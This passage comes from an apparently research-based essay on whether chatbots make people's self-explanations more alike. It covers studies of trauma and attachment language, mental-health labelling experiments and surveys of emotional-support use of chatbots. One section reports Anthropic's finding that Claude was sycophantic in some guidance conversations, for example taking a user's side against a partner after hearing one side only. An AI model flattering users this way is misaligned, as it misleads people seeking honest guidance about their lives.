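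If broader concepts had spread with each new generation, younger people should hold them more often. Haslam and colleagues report that the breadth of people's concepts is unrelated to age, but *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* cites a study of 298 people in which younger participants had broader concepts of mental disorder. Neither result makes it likely that everyone now gives these concepts the same meaning.

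### From infants to attachment styles

Attachment theory began with the British psychiatrist John Bowlby, who argued that small children need a lasting bond with someone who cares for them. In *Six attachment discourses*, Duschinsky, Bakkum and colleagues (2021) note that his popular writing of the 1950s was simpler and had fewer caveats than his later scholarly work, which helped it reach the public.

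The psychologist Mary Ainsworth added types of attachment to the theory. In her laboratory procedure, the Strange Situation, a parent leaves a small child for a few minutes and then returns. Raby, Fraley and Roisman describe in *Categorical or Dimensional Measures of Attachment?* how observers classified children by their behavior at the reunion. Secure children took comfort from the parent, avoidant children ignored the parent, and resistant children both sought contact and fought it. In 1990, other researchers added a disorganized type.

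Cindy Hazan and Phillip Shaver applied three of these types to adults in *Romantic love conceptualized as an attachment process* (1987). Researchers had already described several kinds of lover but had no theory to explain the differences (Fraley, *Adult romantic attachment*, 2000). Hazan and Shaver recruited their first participants by printing a "love quiz" in a Denver newspaper, and 620 people replied. About 56 per cent were classified as secure, 25 per cent as avoidant and 19 per cent as anxious.

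The quiz asked readers which of three short paragraphs described them best. In a later version, the University of Illinois' *The Revised Hazan & Shaver (1987) Three-Category Measure*, the first paragraph begins "I am somewhat uncomfortable being close to others". So adult attachment styles were in the mass media from the start, and readers could find out their own in a minute or two.

By the end of the 1990s, many researchers had moved from attachment types to two scales, one for anxiety about losing a partner and one for avoidance of closeness. Tests summarized on R. Chris Fraley's research page at the University of Illinois suggest that attachment varies by degree in both infants and adults, rather than falling into separate groups. Attachment also varies between relationships. Someone can be guarded with one person and at ease with another, so one of Fraley's questionnaires has separate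 questions about a person's mother, father, partner and best friend.

The attachment types survived in popular accounts. Duschinsky and colleagues argue that a popular theory has to sound obvious yet seem to offer deeper insight, and has to fit many ordinary situations. So popular writers tend to treat the types as fixed and separate, ignore the more cautious findings of meta-analyses, and keep the quiz's assumption that people can recognize their own style. Moscovici's French respondents had simplified Freud in a similar way. *Practitioner Review*, a guide for people who work with young children and their families, reports that the misreadings have reached professionals too.

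This simplification removes variety before any chatbot is involved. If people can distinguish only five levels on each of the two scales, they can describe one relationship in 25 ways, and their relationships with a mother, father, partner and friend together in 390,625 ways. Many of these combinations would be rare, but the popular version has only three or four descriptions for the whole person.

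Many people have met that version. According to The Irish Times' *Attachment theory* (2023), Amir Levine and Rachel Heller's guide to attachment styles, *Attached*, spent weeks on the *New York Times* best-seller list in 2021 and 2022, more than ten years after it came out. The hashtag #attachmentstyle had nearly a billion views on TikTok. Some videos listed things that viewers had probably taken for their personality and described them as really their attachment style.

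### What people post about trauma

*#TraumaTok* (Woolard, Paciente and colleagues, 2024) analyzes 245 TikTok videos about trauma, collected in December 2022, about a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The sample consisted of the first 50 videos under each of five hashtags, minus duplicates. One of the hashtags, #trauma, had 14.6 billion views. About two thirds of the videos told a personal story, and about a fifth gave instruction. In 39 videos the speaker claimed some expertise, and more of these speakers called themselves coaches than psychologists or doctors.

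Child maltreatment came up in 75 videos, domestic violence in 24 and a death in 18. This suggests that many people who use the word "trauma" in public mean something grave by it, despite talk of its meaning being diluted. The sample consists of the top search results for trauma, so it doesn't show what an ordinary user sees.

Woolard and colleagues did not check whether the advice was accurate. *Portrayals of Depression on TikTok* checked 210 videos about depression and found low accuracy in those by medical professionals as well as in everyone else's. Only about half of the videos mentioned at least one core symptom of depression and one other symptom. Viewers' engagement with a video depended on personal experience, emotional appeals and background music, but not on accuracy, so the explanations that spread furthest on TikTok may be the ones that make the best stories.

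### Anorexia in Hong Kong

A borrowed explanation might also change what people feel and do. The best-known case for this comes from Hong Kong, where the psychiatrist Sing Lee was treating patients with anorexia in the late 1980s. Western textbooks put a fear of becoming fat at the centre of the illness. In *Fat phobic and non-fat phobic anorexia nervosa* (1993), Lee and colleagues described 70 patients, more than half of whom had no such fear. Many said they didn't eat because their stomachs felt bloated or they had no appetite.

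In November 1994, a fourteen-year-old schoolgirl with anorexia collapsed and died on a busy street in Hong Kong. Newspapers covered her death at length and often explained the illness in Western terms, as dieting gone too far. *The changing profile of eating disorders at a tertiary psychiatric clinic in Hong Kong* (Lee et al., 2010) reviewed 195 patients with eating disorders at one clinic. The clinic saw about twice as many of these patients between 1998 and 2007 as in the previous eleven years, and those with anorexia were more likely to fear fatness in the later period.

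The American journalist Ethan Watters made the case famous in *Crazy Like Us* (2010). He argues that unhappy young women learned a new way to express their distress from the coverage and then developed the illness they had read about. If he is right, a few months of news changed how people explained not eating and also increased the number who stopped eating.

Another possible explanation is that Hong Kong's slimming industry was growing in the same years and women there were under more pressure to be thin, which could have made them afraid of fatness even without newspaper coverage. Publicity may also have led families and doctors to notice cases they would once have missed, or patients may have learned from it which reason psychiatrists expected to hear. A large minority of the patients in the 1993 study already feared fatness, so the 1994 coverage can't have introduced the idea.

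Lee's later figures also complicate the claim that patients had one illness and learned a new explanation for it. Patients without the fear had weighed less before they fell ill and were less dissatisfied with their bodies, so some of them may have had a different problem from the start. Data from a single clinic can't settle which is true. The case is good evidence that the typical account of an illness can change within about ten years, but much weaker evidence that the media caused the change.

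### Other reasons for using the words

Similar doubts apply to the spread of trauma language in general. People might use it more because they are more distressed or less ashamed to talk, or because they and their doctors have become better at recognizing trauma.

Greater distress alone would make the word "trauma" more common, but it wouldn't obviously explain why the word became less associated with "physical" and more associated with "sexual". Less shame would explain it, since people who had kept quiet about abuse could now describe it. Better recognition would too, and Haslam and McGrath accept that psychiatrists had evidence for widening the definition. In both cases the shared word would often have replaced silence or a wrong explanation, as "sexual harassment" did for women in Carmita Wood's position. Counting words in books can't show which of these happened.

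*Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* reviews studies in which people with broader concepts of mental disorder reported less stigma and more mental health problems, and were more likely to diagnose themselves. People were surveyed only once in these studies, so the results don't show whether broader concepts led them to see problems in themselves. Having a problem may also broaden someone's concept of mental disorder.

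People can also use a psychological term without understanding themselves through it. Psychologists and journalists wrote much of the text in these corpora, and they were seldom writing about themselves. Some people use the terms for practical reasons. *Distressed or De-stressed?* points to research on how students use diagnostic language to get help from counselling and disability services, which need problems described in terms they can process. For example, a student might write "anxiety" on the form but tell her sister that she is homesick.

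People sometimes know the official word but choose another. Haslam and McGrath describe interviews by Carol Kidron and colleagues with the children of Holocaust survivors in Israel, a group researchers had long studied for signs of inherited trauma. The interviewees said their parents' trauma had not passed to them, but readily called themselves "scratched" by it. Counting how often Israelis mention trauma would not have revealed this.

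### The baseline for any effect of AI

By the time ChatGPT appeared, someone who wondered why they pulled away from partners could find the term "avoidant attachment" in a best-seller or on their phone. *The rise of diagnostic identities in society* points out that diagnostic language had also entered schools, workplaces and the law. A fair test of chatbots' influence therefore has to compare it with that of books, television and social media.

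Social media feeds also affect what people post. *Algorithmic Cultivation* (2026) compared people who used one of three feeds with people who didn't. The feed users' posts moved further towards those of their feed, by 0.27 to 0.43 standard deviations in style and 0.19 to 0.51 in content, which are small to medium effects. Each feed had its own norms, so people who used the same feed could grow more alike while the feeds stayed different, much as happened among readers of Catholic and Communist papers in France.

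The existing trend matters for any comparison of writing from before and after ChatGPT's release. If a word's frequency triples over 24 years, roughly as that of "trauma" did in the American sample, it grows by about 4.7 per cent a year. If that rate had continued, the word would have become about 15 per cent more common in the three years after the release, even without chatbots. Researchers who ignored the trend would mistakenly attribute that whole increase to AI.

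Earlier media may also have left chatbots with less variety to remove. People who have spent years watching videos about attachment styles might start with a variance well below the 1 assumed in the population model. Chatbots could then reduce variety less than the model suggests, and in some cases increase it. For example, if a chatbot explained to three TikTok users that attachment varies by degree and between relationships, their accounts of themselves might become more varied.

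## What a supplied explanation does to the person who adopts it

Word counts can show only that an explanation has spread. To learn how it affects the people who adopt it, psychologists have to give it to some people and not to others, then compare the two groups. They have run a fair number of such experiments without AI.

### Changing what counts as trauma

Payton Jones and Richard McNally tested whether a broad concept of trauma makes people more vulnerable. In *Does broadening one's concept of trauma undermine resilience?* (2020), they randomly assigned 293 people to receive material that described trauma either as almost any event that causes emotional distress or as something extreme, such as rape or war. Everyone then watched a short film clip involving a mutilated corpse. Days later they reported symptoms such as nightmares and intrusive memories.

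The material changed what people counted as trauma. People with broader concepts also felt worse after the clip and more often called it a personal trauma, and those who called it a trauma had more symptoms in the following days. But the researchers randomized only the definition, so these associations don't show that a broader concept caused the distress or the symptoms. An anxious person might hold a broad concept of trauma and also sleep badly after seeing a corpse, without one causing the other. Jones and McNally raise this possibility, and McGrath and Haslam found that people with broader concepts of harm were somewhat more prone to negative emotions.

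Foulkes, Winterburn and colleagues review this experiment and ten others in *The psychological consequences of mental health awareness efforts*. They report that people who had read the broad definition were more likely to call the clip a trauma at least two days later, but had no more symptoms than the others, so there is no clear sign that the definition changed how distressing the experience was.

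A person's concept can also narrow. In *Exposure to descriptions of traumatic events narrows one's concept of trauma*, Jones, Levari and colleagues (2022) had 276 and then 267 American adults classify descriptions of events one after another. Reading about traumatic events made them stricter about what they called trauma. Someone who watches many videos about child abuse might therefore become less likely to call a bad year at school traumatic.

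### A label without new symptoms

The clearest evidence that people adopt a label comes from a trial with students in Toronto. Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025), in *Inform and do no harm*, randomly assigned groups of healthy young adults to one of three half-hour workshops, and 215 people completed the study. The first workshop covered hidden signs of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in adults and included a video of a well-known advocate talking about her diagnosis. At the end, participants wrote about whether they recognized the symptoms in themselves. The second had the same ADHD content plus a short lesson on the nocebo effect, in which expecting a symptom leads people to notice or develop it. The third was about sleep and dreams.

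Participants rated the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the share who chose 3 or more.

| Workshop | Before | Straight after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with the nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

Reported symptoms of ADHD did not rise in any group. The figures for self-diagnosis count people who chose the midpoint, so some of the 58 per cent had only stopped disagreeing. Sandra and colleagues call the self-diagnoses false because they had excluded anyone with a psychiatric diagnosis or a high score on a screening test. But they set the limit at 18 out of 24, and the test's usual threshold for risk is 14, so a few participants may have had ADHD. Still, participants who began with more symptoms were no more likely to adopt the label, which suggests the workshop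 did not mostly help people with mild ADHD recognize it.

The ADHD workshop made participants' answers more varied. Before it, two participants picked at random would have been on the same side of the line about 60 per cent of the time (0.28² + 0.72²), compared with about 51 per cent afterwards. When a label spreads from a minority to about half of a group, the group becomes more varied on that question. This label would have had to spread to more than 72 per cent of participants to leave them more alike than they began. The reasons people give for their lapses, however, could have become more alike. If one student used to blame bad sleep for losing her keys, and another blamed boredom, both might now blame ADHD.

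Foulkes and colleagues describe similar results for other labels. In an experiment with 654 people, those who saw a selfie with a caption that treated anxiety as common and normal were more likely to think they might have an anxiety disorder, but were no more anxious. The effect depended partly on how much they liked and identified with the person in the selfie. In an experiment with 60 people, reading that food addiction was real led more people to diagnose themselves with it, but they ate no more than the others.

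Information about the individual seems to have a stronger effect. In one experiment that Foulkes and colleagues review, people answered a questionnaire about their symptoms, and a week later the researchers showed them some of their answers and asked for explanations. The researchers had secretly raised some of the scores for emotional distress. People accepted the false scores as their own, and after another week they were more likely to report that distress. This experiment is probably the closest of these to what happens with a chatbot, because people received a description of themselves and then had to make sense of it.

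How people respond to false information about themselves depends on what it implies. In another experiment, researchers gave people a bogus biological test and told them that a chemical imbalance was causing their depressive symptoms. The participants became more pessimistic about recovering and found drugs more credible than psychotherapy. Women who were falsely told that they had strong tendencies towards food addiction ate less in a taste test afterwards, apparently because they had become more concerned about their diet.

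### Prevalence inflation and the school trials

In 2023, Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews proposed that efforts to raise awareness of mental health problems may be contributing to the rise in reported problems. They call this the prevalence inflation hypothesis. It has four steps:

1. Campaigns, lessons and posts teach people about mental health problems.
2. Some people recognize a real problem they had missed, while others begin to interpret milder distress as a disorder.
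3. The label changes how some of them see themselves and what they do, and this makes their symptoms worse.
4. Reported rates rise, and this prompts more campaigns.

For example, someone who decides that their ordinary nerves are an anxiety disorder might start avoiding parties, and get more anxious about them as a result. This is close to Hacking's looping effect, with the added claim that the loop increases suffering.

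The experiments with general information support step 2 but show little sign of step 3. They lasted a week at most, though, and avoiding parties could take months to make someone worse. *Testing the diagnostic expansion hypothesis with a population-based survey* asked Australians about short descriptions of a person called Sam. People who labelled Sam depressed were no more distressed themselves than those who didn't, for any of the descriptions. But for one of the milder descriptions, they reported more days on which they couldn't carry out their usual activities, and more of them intended to look for patterns in their own anxiety. The researchers surveyed everyone only once, so either the label or the difficulties could have come first.

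Schools offer a longer test because they can teach whole classes about mental health and follow the pupils for months. In the MYRIAD trial (Willem Kuyken and colleagues, 2022), more than 8,000 pupils at 85 British schools had either a course in mindfulness or their usual lessons on social and emotional skills. A year later, the mindfulness group was no better off in depression, behaviour or wellbeing. In the WISE Teens trial (Lauren Harvey and colleagues, 2023), just over 1,000 Australian teenagers had either ordinary classes or eight weeks of lessons in skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have great difficulty managing their emotions. By the end, those taught the skills were more anxious and depressed than the comparison group and got on worse with their parents. Most of these differences faded over the following months, but the worse relationships with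 parents lasted.

Neither course mainly taught pupils about diagnoses, so neither trial tests the hypothesis directly. Labels could still be harmful despite MYRIAD's result, because the lessons offered few labels and many pupils hardly practised the exercises. Some pupils may also have improved while others got worse, leaving an average of zero. The WISE Teens result fits the idea that attending to distress increases it, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that teenagers raised problems at home that nobody there knew how to solve.

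A trial of lessons specifically about mental health awareness comes closer. According to Foulkes and colleagues, it involved 12,166 pupils at 153 schools, and pupils reported more symptoms of anxiety and low mood nine to twelve months after the lessons. But the trial measured what pupils reported, so they may have become better at noticing or admitting to feelings they already had. Step 2 of the hypothesis predicts that some of the increase in reported symptoms would be accurate.

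Meta-analyses find that such programmes slightly reduce symptoms for a short time on average, although many of the underlying studies are poor. A review of school courses based on mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy found at least one negative effect in 9 per cent of all trials and 33 per cent of the high-quality ones. Better trials may simply be more likely to detect harm.

Some of the spread may also happen between pupils. In a study of more than 700,000 young people, those who had a classmate with a diagnosed mental disorder in ninth grade were more likely to be diagnosed later themselves, even after the researchers allowed for differences between parents, schools and areas. They may have picked up symptoms from each other, or just become more willing to see a doctor.

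### When a label helps

For someone who really is depressed, learning the word may be the first step to treatment. In Ontario, visits by people aged 10 to 24 to family doctors and outpatient psychiatrists rose for two months after Bell Let's Talk, a Canadian awareness campaign, spread on Twitter in February 2012. Such campaigns have also reduced stigma in several countries, though Foulkes and colleagues consider many of the studies weak. They note that a professional diagnosis can help adolescents understand themselves and feel that their difficulties are legitimate, but can also leave them feeling ashamed or cut off from others.

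Haslam and Tse (2024), in *Public awareness of mental illness*, argue that people have become better at recognizing mental illness when it is present and may have become worse at recognizing when it is absent. If they are right, an awareness campaign could prompt a woman who has been depressed for years to finally see a doctor, but also lead her flatmate, who has had a miserable month, to mistakenly conclude that she is ill too.

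The same label can also come with different ideas about whether the problem can change. In another experiment, people read posts that described mental health problems either as treatable and partly under a person's control, or as permanent. Those who read the hopeful posts believed more strongly that people can influence their own symptoms. This may matter for attachment styles too, since "I tend to keep partners at a distance" leaves more room for change than "I'm an avoidant".

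### One plot for everyone

The experiments closest to the idea of an explanatory template used a whole life story instead of a diagnosis. In *Seeing Your Life Story as a Hero's Journey Increases Meaning in Life*, Rogers, Chicas and colleagues (2023) used a plot that the mythologist Joseph Campbell had identified in ancient myths and that also appears in many modern films. They reduced it to seven elements: a protagonist, a shift in circumstances, a quest, allies, a challenge, a transformation and a legacy. The researchers included McAdams, who had studied redemptive life stories.

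In one experiment, 240 people wrote their life story in two or three paragraphs. Two days later, half of them answered a prompt about each element of a hero's journey, such as who had helped them or what had stood in their way, and then described how they might be "a hero on an epic journey". The other half described ordinary things, such as two noticeable objects in their house. Everyone then wrote their life story again. Coders rated the hero group's new stories as somewhat closer to a hero's journey than the other group's, by 0.29 standard deviations. The difference was about twice as large, at 0.57, when people rated how well their own lives fitted that plot, perhaps partly because the last prompt had asked the hero group to describe themselves as heroes.

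In another experiment, with 381 people, those who answered the hero prompts rated their lives as 0.22 standard deviations more meaningful. The effect was small, but it didn't depend on how meaningful people had found their lives the day before. A third experiment compared the full exercise with versions that left out either the seven elements or the heroic framing. Each partial version produced about half the gain of the full exercise, which was too small to distinguish from no gain.

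So a single template, given to everyone, seems to have benefited people with very different lives. This complicates the question of convergence, because each person could be right to accept the template even if they all then told more similar stories. Rogers and colleagues didn't test whether the stories became more similar, but the spread in people's ratings of how well their own lives fitted the plot gives some idea. The table shows this spread for the four experiments that report it for both groups.

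| People | Standard deviation, hero group | Standard deviation, comparison group | Variance in hero group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 20% lower |
| 381 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 14% lower |
| 275 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 23% lower |
| 267 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 10% higher |

The average fall is about 13 per cent, with larger experiments counting for more, but neither the average nor any single difference is large enough to rule out chance. In the population model, a fall of that size would mean that people gave the template a weight of about 0.07, compared with 0.3 in the earlier example. In the one experiment where coders rated the stories themselves, the spread was identical in the two groups. The stories had all moved a little towards the plot but had not become more uniform in how far they followed it.

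The comparison task may also make the hero's journey look more special than it is, because participants described household objects rather than telling their lives as a different kind of story. A tragedy or a comedy might have worked as well. *The House with a Million Windows*, which uses AI to reframe personal stories in several literary styles, notes that earlier experiments of this kind had concentrated on the hero's journey. The John Templeton Foundation's *Your Hero's Journey* suggests that the plot may matter less in some cultures, and mentions the popularity of tragedy in Russian literature.

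Osler discusses the worry that people can feel they understand something when they don't, and one result from Rogers and colleagues fits it. After the hero exercise, people looked at strings of letters, half of which followed a hidden rule. They judged about 11 per cent more strings to fit the rule than the comparison group did, but were no more accurate. The exercise had made them readier to see patterns, including ones that weren't there, though how strongly they saw their own life as a hero's journey didn't explain the difference.

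### Therapists and their clients

Link 3 requires people to keep an explanation as well as adopt it. The experiments show that people do adopt explanations, and that this can change how they feel or act, for better or worse. The effects are modest and differ from person to person. There is much less evidence on whether people keep the explanations, since the ADHD trial followed them for a week and Rogers and colleagues measured meaning in life straight after the exercise. Psychotherapy lasts much longer and, like talking with a chatbot, involves private conversations that help a person interpret their life.

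In 1955 the psychologist David Rosenthal published a study of 12 patients. He had used questions about sex, aggression and authority to measure their moral values before and after therapy. The patients who improved had moved towards their therapist's values, and those who didn't improve had tended to move away. Later studies often found a similar link between improvement and convergence. But in 1992 Timothy Kelly and Hans Strupp examined 36 pairs of patients and therapists and found the link mainly in the therapists' own ratings of improvement. A therapist may think a patient is doing well partly because the patient has started to agree with them.

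Recovery could also make people's values more like those of most healthy adults, including therapists, without the therapist persuading them. The samples were small, and few researchers measured values again long after therapy ended, so these studies don't reliably show how large the shift is or how long it lasts. They also measured values more often than explanations, for which the evidence is largely anecdotal. The psychoanalyst Judd Marmor observed in 1962 that patients seemed to produce whatever material confirmed their analyst's theory. Freudians heard about the Oedipus complex, and Jungians about archetypes.

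If Marmor was right, therapy made patients of the same school more alike but kept patients of different schools different, much as disagreement among psychiatrists did in Hacking's example. The population model can show how much of this variety would remain with only a few chatbots. Suppose each therapist or chatbot has one account that it gives to everyone, and these accounts are drawn at random from a range as wide as people's own views. If people divide evenly among *k* sources, the variance of the accounts they receive averages 1 − 1/*k*, which is 0.999 for a thousand therapists and 0.667 for three chatbots. The table gives the variance of people's views afterwards, given an initial variance of 1.

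| Weight people give to the account | A thousand therapists | Three chatbots | One chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0 |

The number of sources hardly matters when people give the account little weight, because most of the remaining variety comes from the people themselves. It becomes important when they adopt most of what they hear, as they might after months of conversation. Variance also understates how much more often two strangers would have received the same account when there are few sources. This would happen one time in three with three chatbots, but only one time in a thousand with a thousand therapists.

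Real therapists are less varied than this, since many train in the same few methods and use the same diagnostic handbook. But they also adjust their explanations to each client over many sessions, and a chatbot may do so too. In either case, the explanations would vary more than the table suggests.

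## How many people reflect with chatbots, and what they say about it

People usually have to wait to see a therapist, and often have to pay. A chatbot is available at any hour, so it could offer explanations to far more people than therapists ever have. Its actual reach depends on how many people ask it about themselves, and estimates of that number vary widely with what researchers count.

### What companies find in their logs

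The most detailed recent count is in *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and had about 639,000 left after filtering for unique users. An automated classifier labelled 37,657 of these, or about 6 per cent, as requests for personal guidance. Of those, 27 per cent were about health and wellness, 26 per cent about work, 12 per cent about relationships and 11 per cent about money. The rest concerned personal development, parenting, the law, ethics and spirituality.

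The classifier flagged conversations in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, with questions such as "Should I…?". Many of these questions have little to do with self-understanding. For example, someone who asks how to pay off a credit card doesn't usually want to know why they overspend. Conversations about relationships, which are closest to the example of the three people who pull away from partners, made up only about 0.7 per cent of the filtered sample.

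But a practical question can lead to an answer about the person asking. In one conversation that Anthropic describes, someone asked whether their texts were anxious and clingy. Claude Opus 4.7 said that the texts weren't clingy, but that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

Anthropic also measured sycophancy, using an automated grader that checked whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept its position when challenged and praised ideas only as much as they deserved. Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of guidance conversations overall, but 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. For example, it sometimes agreed that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or helped a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

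People pushed back against Claude more often about relationships than about other subjects (in 21 per cent of conversations, compared with an average of 15 per cent). Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the conversations where people pushed back, and in 9 per cent of those where they didn't. So Claude may often have repeated the views of people who were already firm about their relationships, which would tend to preserve the differences between users.

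These rates can change quickly. Anthropic used what it had learned to train its next models, and in a test of relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6. A Claude model also did the grading, and researchers checked only a small part of its work by hand.

Many more people use ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026), which the company last updated in October, covers messages sent from personal accounts between July 2024 and September 2026. OpenAI sorts the messages by topic and by purpose. The purposes are "asking", when the user wants information or advice; "doing", when they want ChatGPT to produce something or perform a task; and "expressing", when they share a view or a feeling without wanting any of these.

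None of these purposes corresponds to reflection. Someone might send a message of each kind in the same evening: "I feel awful tonight", then "Should I leave him?", then "Write him a letter for me".

The Signals data exclude users who say they are under 18 and users who opted out of having their data used for training (OpenAI, 2026). Both exclusions could lower the count of personal conversations, because many teenagers confide in chatbots and people with something private to discuss may be more likely to opt out.

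### Why the percentages don't match

OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* (2025), which reports on a study of 1.5 million conversations, classifies 49 per cent of messages as asking, 40 per cent as doing and 11 per cent as expressing. The working paper behind it, by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard, also sorts messages by topic and puts relationships and personal reflection at 1.9 per cent. A reader could therefore take either 11 or 1.9 per cent as the share of ChatGPT use that is "personal".

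Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reported that 2.9 per cent of conversations with Claude were "affective", meaning that people had them for emotional or psychological reasons, such as wanting counselling, coaching or company.

| Source | What it counts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | Conversations that ask what to do in one's personal life | 6% |
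| Anthropic, 2025 | Conversations with an emotional or psychological motive | 2.9% |
| OpenAI working paper, 2025 | Messages about relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Messages that neither ask for information nor request a task | 11% |

The 2025 and 2026 counts covered different kinds of conversations, so they don't show that personal use of Claude doubled in a year. The 2026 count could include a question about a pension, which the 2025 count would have left out, but it no longer included lonely people who only wanted to chat.

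Neither definition was designed to test this hypothesis. "What should I do about my boyfriend?" is a request for guidance. Someone who asks "Why am I like this with boyfriends?" is much closer to requesting a self-explanation, but the question might not count as a request for guidance because the person isn't asking what to do. The 6 per cent therefore includes many conversations that are irrelevant to the hypothesis and probably misses some relevant ones.

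### How a small share of messages can involve many people

People use chatbots for many things, so even those who confide in one may do so in only a small part of their messages. Suppose 1,000 people each send 200 messages a month, and 200 of them spend 20 of those messages on their feelings. The total is 200,000 messages, of which 4,000 are about feelings:

4,000 / 200,000 = 2%

Only 2 per cent of messages are about feelings, but 20 per cent of the people sent them. The share of messages would also be 2 per cent if, among 1,000 equally active people, 20 talked only about their feelings and the other 980 never mentioned them. We can't tell these cases apart from the share of messages alone, and they have very different implications for a population.

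The share of messages about feelings can fall while people reflect as much as before. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that six months after signing up, users were sending 50 per cent more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. If one of the 200 people went from 200 messages a month to 300, and still sent 20 about feelings, their share would drop from 10 to 6.7 per cent.

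Counting one conversation per user, as Anthropic did, helps only a little in estimating how many people ask for guidance. If each user had 20 conversations in the period and every conversation had the same 6 per cent chance of being about guidance, then 71 per cent of users would have asked for guidance at least once (1 − 0.94²⁰). If the same 6 per cent of users asked every time and the rest never did, the share would be only 6 per cent. The true share could be anywhere between these figures, so researchers have to ask people whether they have sought guidance.

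### What surveys find

KFF (2026), a health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 American adults in February and March 2026. Sixteen per cent had used AI in the past year for information or advice about their mental health, including looking up symptoms and comparing treatments. Nine per cent of adults had talked through personal concerns with it as they might with a companion, which is closer to reflection.

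Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (*Americans and AI 2026*, 2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February. About half used chatbots, and one in ten adults, or about one in five chatbot users, used them for emotional support. In the same survey, one in five adults under 30 said they got emotional support from chatbots (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

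In December 2025, Enock and Margetts asked 2,002 adults in Britain about their use of chatbots (*Large Language Models in the UK*, 2026). Among people who used chatbots at least weekly, 31 per cent used them for personal and emotional support. The examples in the question were talking through relationship problems and getting help with important decisions. The share of all British adults is probably a good deal lower, because the figure covers only regular users and the researchers recruited people online through a paid research platform.

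RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 in November 2025. It found that 19.2 per cent had turned to a chatbot for advice or help when they felt sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1 per cent a year earlier. About as many, 19.8 per cent, had received professional counselling.

| Survey | Group | Use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
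| KFF | US adults | Mental health information or advice, past year | 16% |
| KFF | US adults aged 18–29 | The same | 28% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | US adults | Emotional support | 10% |
| Pew Research Center | US adults aged 18–29 | Emotional support | About 20% |
| Enock and Margetts | UK adults who use chatbots weekly | Personal and emotional support | 31% |
| RAND | Americans aged 12–21 | Advice or help with difficult feelings | 19.2% |

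Question wording probably explains some of the differences. Pew also surveyed teenagers, and 12 per cent said they used chatbots for emotional support or advice (Silberling, 2026, *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*). RAND's sample was partly older, but RAND also asked about ordinary feelings. A boy who asked ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might answer yes to RAND's question and no to Pew's.

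eWeek's *33% of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025) reports a survey by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, in which a third of people had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social interaction. Nearly 10 per cent did so weekly and 4 per cent daily. "Therapy" is a poor description of these uses, which include chatting for company. In RAND's survey, about 43 per cent of the young people who sought such advice did so at least monthly, or about 8 per cent of everyone surveyed.

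There is now good evidence that millions of people sometimes talk to chatbots about their feelings, which supports link 1 in a weak form. The evidence is weaker that most people do, or that many do it often. KFF's figure for use among young adults is 28 per cent. In the population model, with the weight of 0.3 and the small shift used earlier, that level of use would reduce the population's variance by about 12 per cent, roughly three times as much as use by 10 per cent. If chatbots are making people's self-explanations more alike, the effect should appear first among the young. Even 12 per cent is likely to be too high, because the calculation assumes that someone who looked up a symptom once gives a chatbot's account of them a weight of 0.3.

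Chatbot use is also concentrated in a few products. Gottfried and colleagues found that 44 per cent of American adults used ChatGPT, about a quarter used Google's Gemini, and about one in ten or fewer used each of Claude, Grok and Character.ai. Since only about half of adults used any chatbot, nearly nine in ten chatbot users must have used ChatGPT at least sometimes. Real use may therefore be closer to the one-chatbot case than the three-chatbot case in the earlier comparison with a thousand therapists, although ChatGPT doesn't necessarily give everyone the same account.

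### Other people in users' lives

Most users have someone else to talk to. In September 2025, Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI chatbots for mental health have someone else* surveyed 353 people who had used AI for emotional support. About three quarters said they could talk to someone else if they lost access to the chatbot, while 17 per cent said they had nobody. In Anthropic's 2026 study, 22 per cent of people seeking guidance mentioned also turning to friends, family, professionals or other sources. The true share is probably higher, since people have no particular reason to tell a chatbot who else they have asked.

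These other people can add variety only if they hear about the problem, and perhaps about the chatbot's explanation of it. According to RAND, 63 per cent of the young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told no one about it. Secrecy makes it harder for an explanation to spread between friends, and it also means that two friends who got the same explanation may never find out.

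People's opinions of chatbots are less favourable than their use might suggest. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026) surveyed 3,488 American adults in June for *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness*. Among those under 30, 49 per cent thought chatbots did more to hurt people who used them for loneliness, and 23 per cent thought they did more to help. Yet 92 per cent of the young users in RAND's survey found the advice they got at least somewhat helpful. RAND's question was about the respondents' own experience, whereas the other was about people in general. The RAND researchers also warn that users may have liked the advice because chatbots flatter them.

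Enock and Margetts found that 38 per cent of British users trusted chatbots at least somewhat on personal relationships, compared with 63 to 70 per cent on subjects such as health, elections and the law. If people give less weight to what they trust less, chatbots should influence what they believe about the law more than how they explain a divorce.

### What users say they gain and fear

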